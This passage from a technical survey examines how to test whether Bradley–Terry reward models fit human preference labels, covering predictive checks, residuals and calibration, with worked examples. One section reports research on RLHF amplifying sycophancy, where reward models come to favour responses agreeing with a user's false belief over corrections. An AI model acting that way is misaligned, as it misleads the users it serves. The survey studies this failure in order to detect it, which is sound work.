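Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of simulated choices. Some came from a Bradley–Terry model, and others were altered so that no scores could fit them exactly, but the best-fitting scores were the same for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley–Terry choices, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered ones. The learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases, so scores that stabilise as data accumulate are not evidence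 that the model fits.

They also show that scores always exist when the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently for each prompt. This can happen in synthetic data, where one language model writes all the chosen responses and a weaker one writes all the rejected ones. A response's score is then the log of how many times more often the stronger model writes it than the weaker one does. Suppose the stronger model uses headings in 40% of its answers and the weaker one in 5%, and nothing else distinguishes them. A response with headings then scores ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, and one without scores ln(0.60/0.95), or −0.46, so headings add about 2.5 to the score. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly, but the score only indicates which model is more likely to have written the response.

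Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for this independence, and warn that the model may be misspecified when developers create chosen responses by editing rejected ones, as in the typo example. But a failed test is weak evidence of misspecification by itself, because ordinary comparisons fail it even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose half of all responses are good, and good ones beat bad ones 90% of the time. Then 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones are good. If the two were independent, both responses would be good in 21% of pairs, but the actual figure is 25%.

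### How misfit can reverse a conclusion

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an example in which misfit changes the direction of a bias. They study when a reward model will favour responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. If that average is positive, agreeing responses get higher scores on average.

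In the counterexample, a language model gives one of four responses to a prompt. Responses a and b, which agree with the user, have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and responses c and d, which correct the user, have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows how often each pair appears when both responses come from the language model, how often raters choose the first response, and how often the fitted model predicts they will. The last column shows what the predictions would be if every pair appeared equally often.

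| Pair | Share of comparisons | Raters choose the first | Fitted | Fitted, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 16% | 49% | 43% | 30% |
| a, c | 9% | 41% | 40% | 43% |
| a, d | 3% | 13% | 50% | 30% |
| b, c | 47% | 36% | 47% | 64% |
| b, d | 16% | 98% | 58% | 50% |
| c, d | 9% | 6% | 61% | 36% |

The average log-odds in favour of agreement is +0.32 when responses are weighted by how often the language model produces them, but the fitted scores put agreeing responses 0.07 below correcting ones. If the model produced every response equally often, the same preferences would put agreeing responses 0.30 above. Most raters choose b over d, d over c and c over b, and this cycle causes the discrepancy. Any goodness-of-fit test with a reasonable number of repeated labels would detect the problem, because the fitted probability for b against d is wrong by 40 percentage points.

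However, the negative gap has some basis in the preferences, since agreeing responses win only 48% of the comparisons against correcting ones when pairs are weighted in the same way. The average log-odds is positive because b wins 98% of its comparisons with d, which counts heavily on that scale. When no single score fits, two reasonable summaries of the same preferences can give opposite answers about which kind of response is preferred.

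Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound on how much misfit can lower the score gap. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap falls by at most the average error in the probabilities divided by δ(1 − δ). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 3 points, the bound is 0.03/0.09, or about 0.33. An average log-odds of 0.5 in favour of agreement would then guarantee that the reward model favours agreement, but one of 0.2 would not. The bound is of little use when some probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the counterexample, where one is 98%, it allows a drop of almost 9.

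### Whether correct ordering is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models against much of this criticism by arguing that accurate probabilities aren't necessary. A developer who uses best-of-n needs to know only which response is best, and any increasing function of the true reward gives the same answer. They call this property order consistency. It requires raters to choose the better response more often than not, and to do so more reliably as the difference in reward grows, but their choice probabilities don't have to follow a logistic curve. Sun and colleagues therefore propose an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, a classifier that predicts whether each response was chosen or rejected from that response alone.

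The worked example supports their argument, because the Bradley–Terry model fails Pearson's test but still ranks A above B and B above C, as the raters do, so best-of-n would select the right response. More generally, when raters compare all pairs equally often, the maximum-likelihood scores rank responses by their number of wins.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* also gives a formal guarantee that a model which agrees with the labels will mostly agree with the true order, but it is too weak to apply to ordinary data. For a model with accuracy a on the labels, the guaranteed agreement with the true order is at most 1 − 4√(1 − a), before a further deduction for pairs that raters find hard. This bound is zero at 93.75% accuracy, and guaranteeing 80% agreement requires 99.75% accuracy. Both accuracies are above the 85.4% ceiling derived earlier for raters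 who agree on 75% of pairs. The basic argument doesn't depend on this bound, because if most raters prefer the better response in every pair, a model that always predicts the majority's choice has the right order.

Reinforcement learning depends on average scores, so ranking responses correctly is not enough. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always produces the middle response averages 1 under both. A policy that produces the best response 20% of the time and the worst 80% of the time averages 0.4 under the first and 2 under the second. The two reward models rank the responses identically but rank the policies differently, so a developer who trains against the scores also needs to check the margins between them.

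The defence also assumes there is a true order to preserve. In the four-response example there isn't one, and the fitted order depends on which pairs raters saw. With the original shares, c scores highest and d lowest, but with equal shares b scores highest and d is a close second. Best-of-n would correct the user in one case and agree with the false belief in the other, and more labels of the same kind would only make each choice more certain.

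## Comparing real labels with labels simulated from the model

A predictive check works with one label per pair, whereas the most direct tests of a single score need several responses to the same prompt, which most datasets lack. The checker uses the model's probabilities to simulate new labels for the same pairs many times, then checks whether the real labels are unusual compared with the simulated ones. Simulating labels from a preference model is easy because each label is one toss of a weighted coin.

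### From parameters to simulated labels

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that Bayesian statisticians should also calculate how often outcomes would occur under their models. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended Rubin's definition of the posterior predictive check. One of their motivating examples was a brain scan with about six million gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. The best-fitting image under the model had a Pearson statistic of about 30,000, which was clearly too large. A value of 22,000 would have been harder to judge. The usual reference distribution depends on the number of free parameters, and it is unclear how many to count when the image's values can't be negative. The same problem arises with neural networks, and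 simulating data from the model avoids it because the simulations supply the reference distribution.

The check has four steps.

1. Draw a set of parameters from the posterior, the distribution that describes what the training data imply about them. For a reward model, this means drawing a network.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with those parameters. For each pair, choose the first response with probability sigmoid(margin).
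3. Compute the test quantity in the simulated labels.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, then find where the real value falls among the simulated ones. The share of simulated values at least as large as the real one is the posterior predictive p-value.

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the real value against the simulated ones whenever possible, because a plot also shows the size of the misfit.

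Edward's *Model Criticism*, a guide to a software library for probabilistic models, treats an ordinary evaluation metric, such as accuracy, as a predictive check without a reference distribution. On labels simulated from the first section's model A, A's accuracy would be 95%, give or take 0.7 points, so its 70% accuracy on the real labels is far below that range. Model B passes this check and fails only when the checker splits the pairs by length. The accuracy on each half is then about ten standard errors from its expected value.

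The checker has to decide what to hold fixed when simulating labels. A reward model predicts labels for given responses, so the prompts, the responses and the number of labels per rater stay fixed. If the model has terms for individual raters, the checker can keep the estimated terms to test the model on these raters, or draw new terms from the fitted population distribution to test it on the next group the developer hires. Gelman recommends drawing new terms when checking the population distribution.

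Box's version of the check, the prior predictive check, draws parameters from the prior instead of the posterior. Gelman and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 observations that have a mean of 5.1 and a maximum of 8.1. Their model is a normal distribution, and the prior allows its mean to lie anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. In the posterior check, 15% of simulated datasets have a larger maximum, so 8.1 is unremarkable, but in the prior check 8.1 is surprisingly small. A reward model's prior amounts to randomly initialised weights and a penalty on large ones. Nobody proposes this prior as a description of human taste, so a failed prior check would reveal little.

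### A worked check on length

In 1,000 held-out pairs where one response is twice as long as the other, the model's predicted probability that the longer response wins averages 62%, but raters chose it 55% of the time. The win rate in simulated datasets has a standard deviation of √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, so the real rate is 4.6 standard deviations below 62%. Among 10,000 simulated datasets, probably none would have a rate as low as 55%. The model seems to overestimate how often raters prefer longer responses.

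That formula treats every pair as if it had a probability of 62%. If half the pairs had 82% and half 42%, the simulated rates would vary a little less and z would be −5.0. Simulation takes care of this automatically, but it doesn't take care of dependence between labels. Suppose 50 raters supplied 20 labels each, and that residuals from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, because some people like long answers more than others do. The variance of the win rate is then larger by a factor called the design effect:

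1 + (labels per rater − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

The standard deviation rises to 2.1 points and z shrinks to −3.3. The 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 510 independent ones. The model still fails, and the 90% interval for the misfit, from −10.5 to −3.5 points, lies entirely outside a tolerance of ±3 points. If five raters had supplied 200 labels each, however, the design effect would be 10.95 and z only −1.4, so the same 7-point gap could easily reflect the tastes of those five people.

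A checker can avoid estimating the correlation by averaging each rater's residuals and treating the 50 averages as the data. The same problem arises when several pairs share a prompt.

The unadjusted z of −4.6 tests whether the labels behave like independent draws with the stated probabilities. Correlation within raters is enough to violate independence, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the model has misjudged length. The adjusted z of −3.3 tests whether the average probability is right for raters like these, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

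### Approximating a posterior

A developer normally has one trained network rather than a distribution over networks, so can only run a plug-in check. This simulates every dataset from the same fitted parameters, and its result can differ from a full posterior check. Gelman and colleagues modelled deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, requiring the death rate to rise with age at an increasing pace. The plug-in check gave a p-value of 16% and the posterior check 10%. The best-fitting curve lay at the edge of what the requirement allowed, and data simulated from such a curve tend to fit the model badly, so the misfit of the real data looked less unusual than it should have. Their plots also showed that the model predicted too many deaths at the oldest ages, perhaps because the insurer had screened out older people at high risk.

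An ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior. The developer trains several networks with different random seeds, or on resampled versions of the data, and simulates each dataset from one of them. Suppose five networks predict that the longer response wins 59%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 65% of the time. These rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Combining this with the 2.1 points from the clustered labels gives 3.1 points, and z becomes −2.3. All labels in a simulated dataset must come from the same network, because picking a new network for each pair averages out the differences between networks and removes almost all of the extra uncertainty.

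Which value of z to use depends on what the developer wants to check. For a developer who plans to use the network that predicts 62%, the relevant value is −3.3, because that network is wrong by about 7 points whatever the other networks predict. The value of −2.3 tests the training procedure by measuring whether random variation between training runs could explain the error.

Ensembles underestimate uncertainty when their members are too similar. If all the networks start from the same language model and are trained on the same labels, they may make the same wrong prediction. Five networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread of predictions.

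A cheaper approximation puts a distribution on the last layer alone. The developer freezes the rest of the network and treats the last layer as a logistic regression on z, the difference between the two responses' features (here a vector, not a test result). The weights then have an approximately normal posterior, centred on their fitted values, with covariance

(Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where the sum runs over the training pairs, p is the predicted probability, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. Drawing new weights from this distribution takes far less computing than training a new network.

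This approximation treats the features as known. If the network never learned to represent whether a citation is real, no draw of the last layer will reflect uncertainty about citations. The formula also treats clustered labels as independent, which makes the posterior too narrow. A network that has memorised its training labels gives them probabilities close to 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is tiny, so the data appear to contain almost no information about the weights. Fitting the last layer to pairs that the network did not train on avoids this last problem.

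### Choosing what to compare

A check can only reveal faults that affect its test quantity. The following are useful for preference models.

| Test quantity | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Win rate of the longer, more confident or more heavily formatted response | The model gives the feature too much or too little weight |
| Accuracy, compared with accuracy on simulated labels | Margins are too large or too small |
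| Share of trios of responses whose labels form a cycle | No single score fits the choices |
| Spread of raters' agreement with the model | Raters differ in taste or care |
| Win rates and accuracy by topic | Errors that cancel out in the overall average |
| Switches between the first and second position in a rater's session | Raters click without reading, or their standards drift |

The spread across raters can reveal a misfit that another quantity misses. In the length example, each rater's 20 labels give that rater's own win rate for longer responses. If the labels were independent, the 50 rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the standard deviation would exceed 12.6 points in only 5% of simulated datasets. With the correlation of 0.05, it is about 15 points. This is clear evidence that raters differ, even though the same correlation weakened the evidence about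 length.

Even if the model is correct, some labels will form cycles. If it gives probabilities of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 84% for A over C, about 15% of independently labelled trios should form one. A check on cycles also needs the original labels, before any have been filtered out for forming cycles. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) reword each prompt several times, discard the versions whose comparisons contain too many cycles, and rank language models on the rest. This may make a leaderboard more stable, but a check for cycles in the remaining data would pass because of the filter.

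If raters can declare a tie, the rate of ties is another useful quantity to compare. Huang and colleagues use the Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to ties. At a margin of m, it gives a tie the probability ν/(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + ν), where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, the model predicts ties on 33% of pairs with equal scores and 24% of pairs with a margin of 2. If the real rate doesn't fall as margins grow, that suggests raters use ties for something other than close calls, such as skipping difficult prompts.

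Gelman and colleagues argue that the choice of which quantity to compare should depend on the model's purpose. They describe models that reproduced a sample's total badly and estimated the population's total poorly, but could estimate its median very well. Likewise, a developer who plans to use best-of-n should check how often raters reject the highest-scored of several responses, as well as averages over ordinary pairs.

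They also see no need to adjust for the number of quantities, since the purpose is to view the fit from several angles, not to decide whether the model is true. This is reasonable for exploration, but a decision on whether to release a model needs an adjustment, because with 20 independent quantities even a correct model has a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 5%. A developer making such a decision should list the quantities beforehand and set a threshold for the whole list.

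### When the fault is unknown

To run a predictive check, the checker has to design a test quantity, which requires already suspecting the fault. Miller (2025) considers this the most basic limitation of such checks in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*. Miller instead turns each observation into a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model is right. For a preference label, let p be the predicted probability that the rater chooses the first response. The checker draws a number uniformly between 1 − p and 1 if the rater chose the first response, and between 0 and 1 − p otherwise. Standard tests can then show whether these numbers depend on the topic, the rater or the previous label.

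One of Miller's examples is a simulated series of zeros and ones that changes value only 7 times, while independent tosses would produce about 40 changes. The method detected the dependence between neighbouring values (p = 0.000005) and correctly found nothing wrong with the overall frequency. Another example, which resembles repeated labels from the same raters, uses surveys that asked 1,760 young people up to six times whether they smoked regularly. Miller first fitted a model with a separate tendency for each person. Checks showed that smoking also depended on the survey wave and on whether the parents smoked. After Miller added both, another check showed that the personal tendencies did not follow the assumed normal curve. Miller replaced the curve with a mixture of two groups, and the new model passed every test.

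The random draws make the test somewhat less powerful. In the length example, they would move z from −4.6 to about −3.8, as if 30% of the labels were missing. Miller combines the p-values from many draws to limit the effect of chance in any one of them.

Kernel two-sample tests are another way to search for unknown faults. They compare two datasets by means of a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two examples are. When real and simulated labels belong to the same pairs of responses, the comparison reduces to the average, over all combinations of two different pairs i and j, of

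(yᵢ − pᵢ) × (yⱼ − pⱼ) × k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. If the model is right and the labels are independent, this average differs from zero only by chance. It is positive if the model tends to err in the same direction on similar comparisons. For example, suppose the model gave two bulleted answers 80% and 70% chances of beating plain ones, and both lost. If the similarity is 0.9, the two comparisons contribute −0.8 × −0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50.

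Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both the residual and z, so the kernel must change sign as well. One that does is

k(z, z′) = exp(−|z − z′|²/2h²) − exp(−|z + z′|²/2h²)

where h sets how close two comparisons must be to count as similar. Simulated labels supply the threshold. To locate the fault, the checker can average the residuals around any given comparison, weighted by similarity, and read the comparisons where the average is furthest from zero.

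The result depends on the features that define similarity. If they come from the reward model's own last layer, the test can't detect a fault in anything the network ignores, so features from a different model are safer. With thousands of features, all comparisons may look about equally dissimilar, leaving the test with little power. Labels from the same rater can also cause a false alarm. To avoid this, the checker can leave out combinations of comparisons from the same rater, and set the threshold by randomly reversing the signs of all of a rater's residuals together instead of simulating independent labels.

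### Checks that pass by construction

All these checks become weaker when the checker runs them on the labels that trained the model. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) gives an extreme example. A model assumes that observations come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown variance, and the test quantity is the distance of their average from zero. If the observations are all close to one million, the model is obviously wrong, but the fitted variance is then so large that a large average seems unsurprising. With four observations, the plug-in p-value can never fall below 4.6%, however far the observations are from zero.

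When a model is right, the p-values from a well-calibrated check are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but using the data twice, first to fit the model and then to check it, makes them gather around one half. *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, 2000) derives their distribution for large samples. Let r be the share of the test quantity's variance that the estimated parameters account for. The z-score behind the p-value should have a variance of 1, but its variance is 1 − r in a plug-in check and (1 − r)/(1 + r) in a posterior check. The table shows the consequences for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and for a flaw that a calibrated check would detect 80% of the time.

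| r | False alarms, plug-in | Flaws detected, plug-in | False alarms, posterior | Flaws detected, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 0.05% | 21% | below 0.001% | 3% |

A logistic last layer takes this to the limit for some quantities. Maximum likelihood stops where the gradient of the loss is zero, and for logistic regression this means

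Σ (y − p) z = 0

The residuals on the training pairs are uncorrelated with every feature of the layer. Suppose one feature is +1 when the first response is twice as long as the second, −1 when the second is twice as long as the first, and 0 otherwise. The expected number of wins for longer responses then equals the actual number. If longer responses won 58% of these training pairs, the model's expected win rate for them is also 58%, and the length check gives a z of 0.

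This does not show whether the rest of the model is right. If longer responses won 86% of the pairs about explanations and 30% of an equal number of pairs about casual chat, a last layer without any information on topic would predict 58% for both. It would pass the overall length check but be wrong by 28 points on each topic. A penalty on large weights, or stopping the training early, makes the equality approximate. Deep networks can also learn individual training labels, which may hide errors by topic as well.

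### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to avoid using the data twice is to check the model on held-out pairs. In their *Rejoinder* (2000), Bayarri and Berger report Michael Evans's argument that splitting the data is the only way to avoid this double use. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, define a held-out predictive check that builds the reference distribution from one part of the data and computes the real test quantity from the other.

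Miller objects that splitting the data loses information and often requires fitting the model several times. This objection is weaker than usual for reward models, because most developers hold out some pairs anyway. But 1,000 held-out pairs may include only 40 about medicine. To check every label, the developer can divide the data into five parts and train five networks, leaving out a different part each time. Strictly, this checks those five networks and not the one the developer will use. Any split should keep all pairs with the same prompt together. Even then, a passed check applies only to responses like those in the held-out pairs.

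Other remedies keep all the data but correct the p-value. Bayarri and Berger remove the test quantity's own contribution from the posterior before simulating. This requires computing the probability of the observed test quantity under every setting of the parameters, which is hardly feasible for a neural network. Another correction simulates whole training sets and refits the model to each, to find the p-values that a correct model would produce. For a reward model, 100 simulated training sets would mean 100 more training runs.

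*Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (Cademartori, 2023) proposes combining several test quantities into a joint p-value, the probability that all of them are larger in a simulated dataset than in the real one. This makes the check harder to pass, but the joint p-value needs a stricter threshold. If two independent quantities each have a p-value of 0.2, the joint p-value is 0.04. Even when the model is correct and the separate p-values are well calibrated, a joint p-value that low occurs 17% of the time, and a test at the 5% level needs a threshold of about 0.009. The method gains most when simulated datasets with a high value of one quantity tend to have a low value of another, though finding such quantities takes some thought.

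Another weakness is that a poor model may pass as easily as a good one. Moran and colleagues' posterior predictive null addresses this by testing whether data simulated from one model would pass a check designed for another. In their example, the data form three clusters, and models with one to four clusters all pass their own held-out checks. Data simulated from the one- and two-cluster models fail the three-cluster model's check, but data from the three-cluster model pass the four-cluster model's check. The fourth cluster therefore adds nothing that this check can detect.

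A developer could also use simulated labels to test whether a check can distinguish a reward model from a simple rule about length. Suppose the reward model gives the response it scores higher a 70% chance of winning in every pair, and that response is the longer one in 80% of pairs. Under the model, longer responses should win 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62% of the time. A rule that gives every longer response a 62% chance predicts the same rate, so checking how often longer responses win can't distinguish the two. Checking accuracy can, because labels simulated from the reward model agree with its ranking in 70% of pairs, while labels simulated from the rule agree with that ranking in only 57%. The developer still needs the real labels to check whether either model is right.

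### Whether p-values should be uniform

Gelman rejects the premise behind most of these corrections. *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013) argues that a p-value of 0.4 already has a clear meaning: if the model is right, a new dataset has a 40% chance of giving a larger value of the test statistic than the real one. On this view, a false model that predicts some aspect of the data well should pass the check for that aspect.

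In one of the two examples, a single observation of 500 comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the mean is centred near zero, with a standard deviation of 100. The posterior p-value is 0.49, while a version corrected to be uniformly distributed under the model gives 0.0000003. Gelman prefers 0.49 because the posterior, centred almost exactly on 500, is fine even though the prior was wrong.

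In the other example, Gelman concedes that the corrected version works better. Only 10 of 1,000 values are known, and the analyst fills in the other 990 from the model before checking the shape of the distribution. The check almost never fails, because nearly all the data come from the model under test. The same thing can happen if a developer uses a reward model to label pairs that people never saw. Suppose people labelled 200 of the 1,000 length pairs and the reward model labelled the other 800. The 7-point gap shrinks to 1.4 points and z shrinks to about −0.9, while the 200 human labels alone give a z of −2.0.

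Cademartori replies that criticism has to stop when someone decides to use the model, and that it then matters how hard the checks were to pass. Posterior p-values also tend to cluster more tightly around one half as a model gains parameters, so repeated improvement can lead to a model that is almost impossible to reject. Middling p-values may therefore mean very little. Small ones remain trustworthy. Cademartori cites a theorem by Xiao-Li Meng which implies that, if the model and its prior are right, a posterior p-value of 1% or less occurs at most 2% of the time.

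This dispute matters little for most reward models, because a finished network has fixed parameters and the hypothesis under test on held-out pairs is therefore a single distribution. The plug-in p-value is then uniform, apart from small steps due to counting, and it is also the direct probability statement that Gelman wants. Developers do have to choose between the two positions when they check a model on its training data, or when the model has a separate term for every rater. In those cases Cademartori's argument seems stronger, because a decision to train a policy relies on the checks that the reward model passed.

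### Predictive checks on other models of choice

Published predictive checks on language-model reward models are hard to find, so the procedure is best seen as borrowed from other fields. In the closest study, *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model for choices among several options, with separate scores for each target, and tested it with a posterior predictive check and a Pearson test. The model failed to a similar degree on questions designed to make it fail and on random questions.

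Their model assumes that the scores for all targets come from one normal distribution, whose standard deviation it estimates from the data. A checker could treat prompts the same way, so that even prompts with few labels would help estimate how far apart scores typically are. Corrêa and colleagues also designed a predictive check for whether the respondents form a single population. Their data passed, and they conclude that the population is homogeneous and that the available options influenced the choices. Passing supports that conclusion only to the extent that the check would have detected groups of a realistic size.

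Researchers have also applied predictive checks to models that involve language models in other ways, as Sohail and colleagues did with their simulated games. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) uses numbers from language models to predict people's choices in communication games, and checks whether the observed choice rates fall within the range of the simulated ones. These examples show that the calculations are practical for choice data, but not which test quantities would catch the faults that matter when a developer trains a policy against the scores.

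## Looking for patterns in the errors

A failed predictive check may not show which responses cause the misfit. To find out, the checker has to examine the residuals for individual pairs, which are the differences between the observed labels and the model's predicted probabilities. These pairs should be held out from training, because fitting pushes many averages of the training residuals to zero.

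### Residuals for a single choice

Let y be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of that choice. Statisticians use three kinds of residual for such data:

raw = y − p

Pearson = (y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

deviance = √(−2 × log of the probability given to the observed label), with the sign of y − p

| Predicted probability | Label | Raw | Pearson | Deviance |
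|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.70 | −1.53 | −1.55 |
| 98% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0 | −0.98 | −7.00 | −2.80 |

If the model is right, Pearson residuals have a variance of 1 at every predicted probability, so a confident prediction that fails stands out. A squared deviance residual is twice the pair's contribution to the loss, so deviance residuals are useful for finding the pairs that contribute most. They are less useful for measuring bias, because their average isn't zero even when the model is right. It is 0.13 at a predicted probability of 70%, for example. Raw residuals do average zero then, and they are in percentage points.

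A single residual is not very informative. If the model gives the first response a 70% chance of being chosen, the residual is either 0.30 or −0.70, however good the model is. A plot of raw residuals against predicted probabilities therefore always shows two sloping lines, so the checker has to average residuals over bins of similar pairs. In a bin of 100 pairs with predictions near 70%, the average has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If raters chose the first response in 58 of those pairs, the average residual is −12 percentage points, or 2.6 standard errors below zero.

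### Files in which every label is 1

Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If a program always loads the chosen response first, every label is 1 and every residual is positive. The observed frequency is then 100% even where the model predicts 30%. Even a calibrated model that gives one response in each pair a 70% chance of being chosen would have an average residual of 42 percentage points.

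*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, stores the preferred item second in every comparison, so all its labels are 1. The paper notes that, as a result, its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

The remedy is to randomly choose which response comes first in each pair and set the label to match. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead enters every pair in both orders, with opposite labels. This avoids the randomness, but 1,000 pairs entered twice provide no more information than 1,000 pairs entered once, so standard errors should account for the duplication. Before shuffling, the checker should record which response the rater saw first, since that order may explain some of the errors.

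### Calibration

A reliability curve groups pairs into bins by predicted probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. The curve follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated and is flatter if the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and frequency, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

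A useless model can easily have a low ECE. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that binned measures go to zero if a model returns the dataset's average for every input. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the responses are in random order. Chance also inflates the ECE. With 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins and predictions spread evenly, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 3 percentage points. The checker should therefore compare the measured ECE with ECEs computed from simulated labels.

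The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², rewards a model for telling pairs apart as well as for calibration. If all predictions in a bin are equal, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between predictions and frequencies. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, which is 0.25 when the order is random. The table applies these definitions to models A and B from the first section, which were both right on 70% of pairs.

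| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Model B, corrected for length | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Model A's only disadvantage against B is its overconfidence. Model B's predictions are off by 20 points in opposite directions in the two length groups, but it has no calibration error because these errors fall in the same bin and cancel. Correcting them would lower its Brier score by 0.04, the square of 0.20. A checker can find such errors only by drawing a separate reliability curve for each subgroup.

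Measured calibration also depends on what the labels represent. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for a baseline and 5.2% for its best model on RewardBench, a public benchmark whose labels mark one response as better. If 70% of people would choose that response, a model that predicts 70% looks underconfident on the benchmark, even though it describes people's preferences correctly. On the benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, though the association was imperfect and varied between categories of prompt.

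### What rescaling repairs

Temperature scaling would fix model A. It divides all margins by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out pairs, so it can correct general overconfidence but not errors in how a model ranks responses.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared temperature scaling with further training of language-model judges. The table gives their results for a judge based on Gemma 2 9B, tested on 1,000 prompts with ten labels each.

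| | Agreement with majority | ECE (points) | Brier score | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 80.7% | 12.9 | 0.142 | 79.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 8.3 | 0.122 | 79.6% |
| Further training | 87.1% | 8.8 | 0.095 | 89.3% |

Temperature scaling gives a slightly better ECE than training. However, the other columns show that it didn't change the verdicts, which still depend on the order of the answers.

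The training rewarded the judge with 1 − (q − y)², where q is the probability it stated and y is 1 if the labeler preferred the response and 0 otherwise. If a share p of people prefer the response, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. With p at 70%, the expected penalty is 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.21 for stating 70%. One label per pair is therefore enough to teach a judge about disagreement. In the experiments, 50,000 prompts with one label each gave better results than 5,000 with ten each, but the training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied these labels while playing randomly chosen personas. On a separate test with human labels, the trained judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4.

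A single constant also can't account for people disagreeing more about some responses than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. They give each response a mean and a variance, which in effect gives each pair its own temperature. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these numbers, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. To set the scale, they add labels that record whether a response clears each of two quality thresholds. In their experiments, other reward models or language-model judges supplied these labels, so a checker would also have to examine those models' errors.

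### Regressing residuals on features

A regression of residuals on features of the responses shows which features are associated with errors. The checker codes each feature as a difference, for example +1 if only the first response contains a list, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. With this coding, a regression without a constant term gives the same result whichever response comes first.

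A prompt's topic doesn't change sign when the responses are swapped, so the checker has to handle it differently. The checker can multiply the topic variable by one that does change sign, such as +1 if the first response has the higher score and −1 if the second does. The coefficient on the product then shows whether the model is overconfident on that topic.

Suppose a model overrates responses with lists by 8 points but makes no error about length. In 1,200 held-out pairs, one response is much longer and is the only one with a list. In 200 pairs, only the shorter response has a list. In 600 pairs, the responses differ only in length, and in another 600, they differ only in whether they have a list. The other two features in the table are unrelated to length or lists. A negative number means that people chose the response with the feature less often than predicted.

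| Feature | Pairs that differ | Average residual (points) | Coefficient in joint regression | 90% interval | Tolerance of ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer | 2,000 | −4.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 | passes |
| Has a list | 2,000 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −10.0 to −6.0 | fails |
| Agrees with the user | 400 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −6.9 to 0.9 | undecided |
| Higher-scored, medical topic | 300 | −9.0 | −9.0 | −13.5 to −4.5 | fails |

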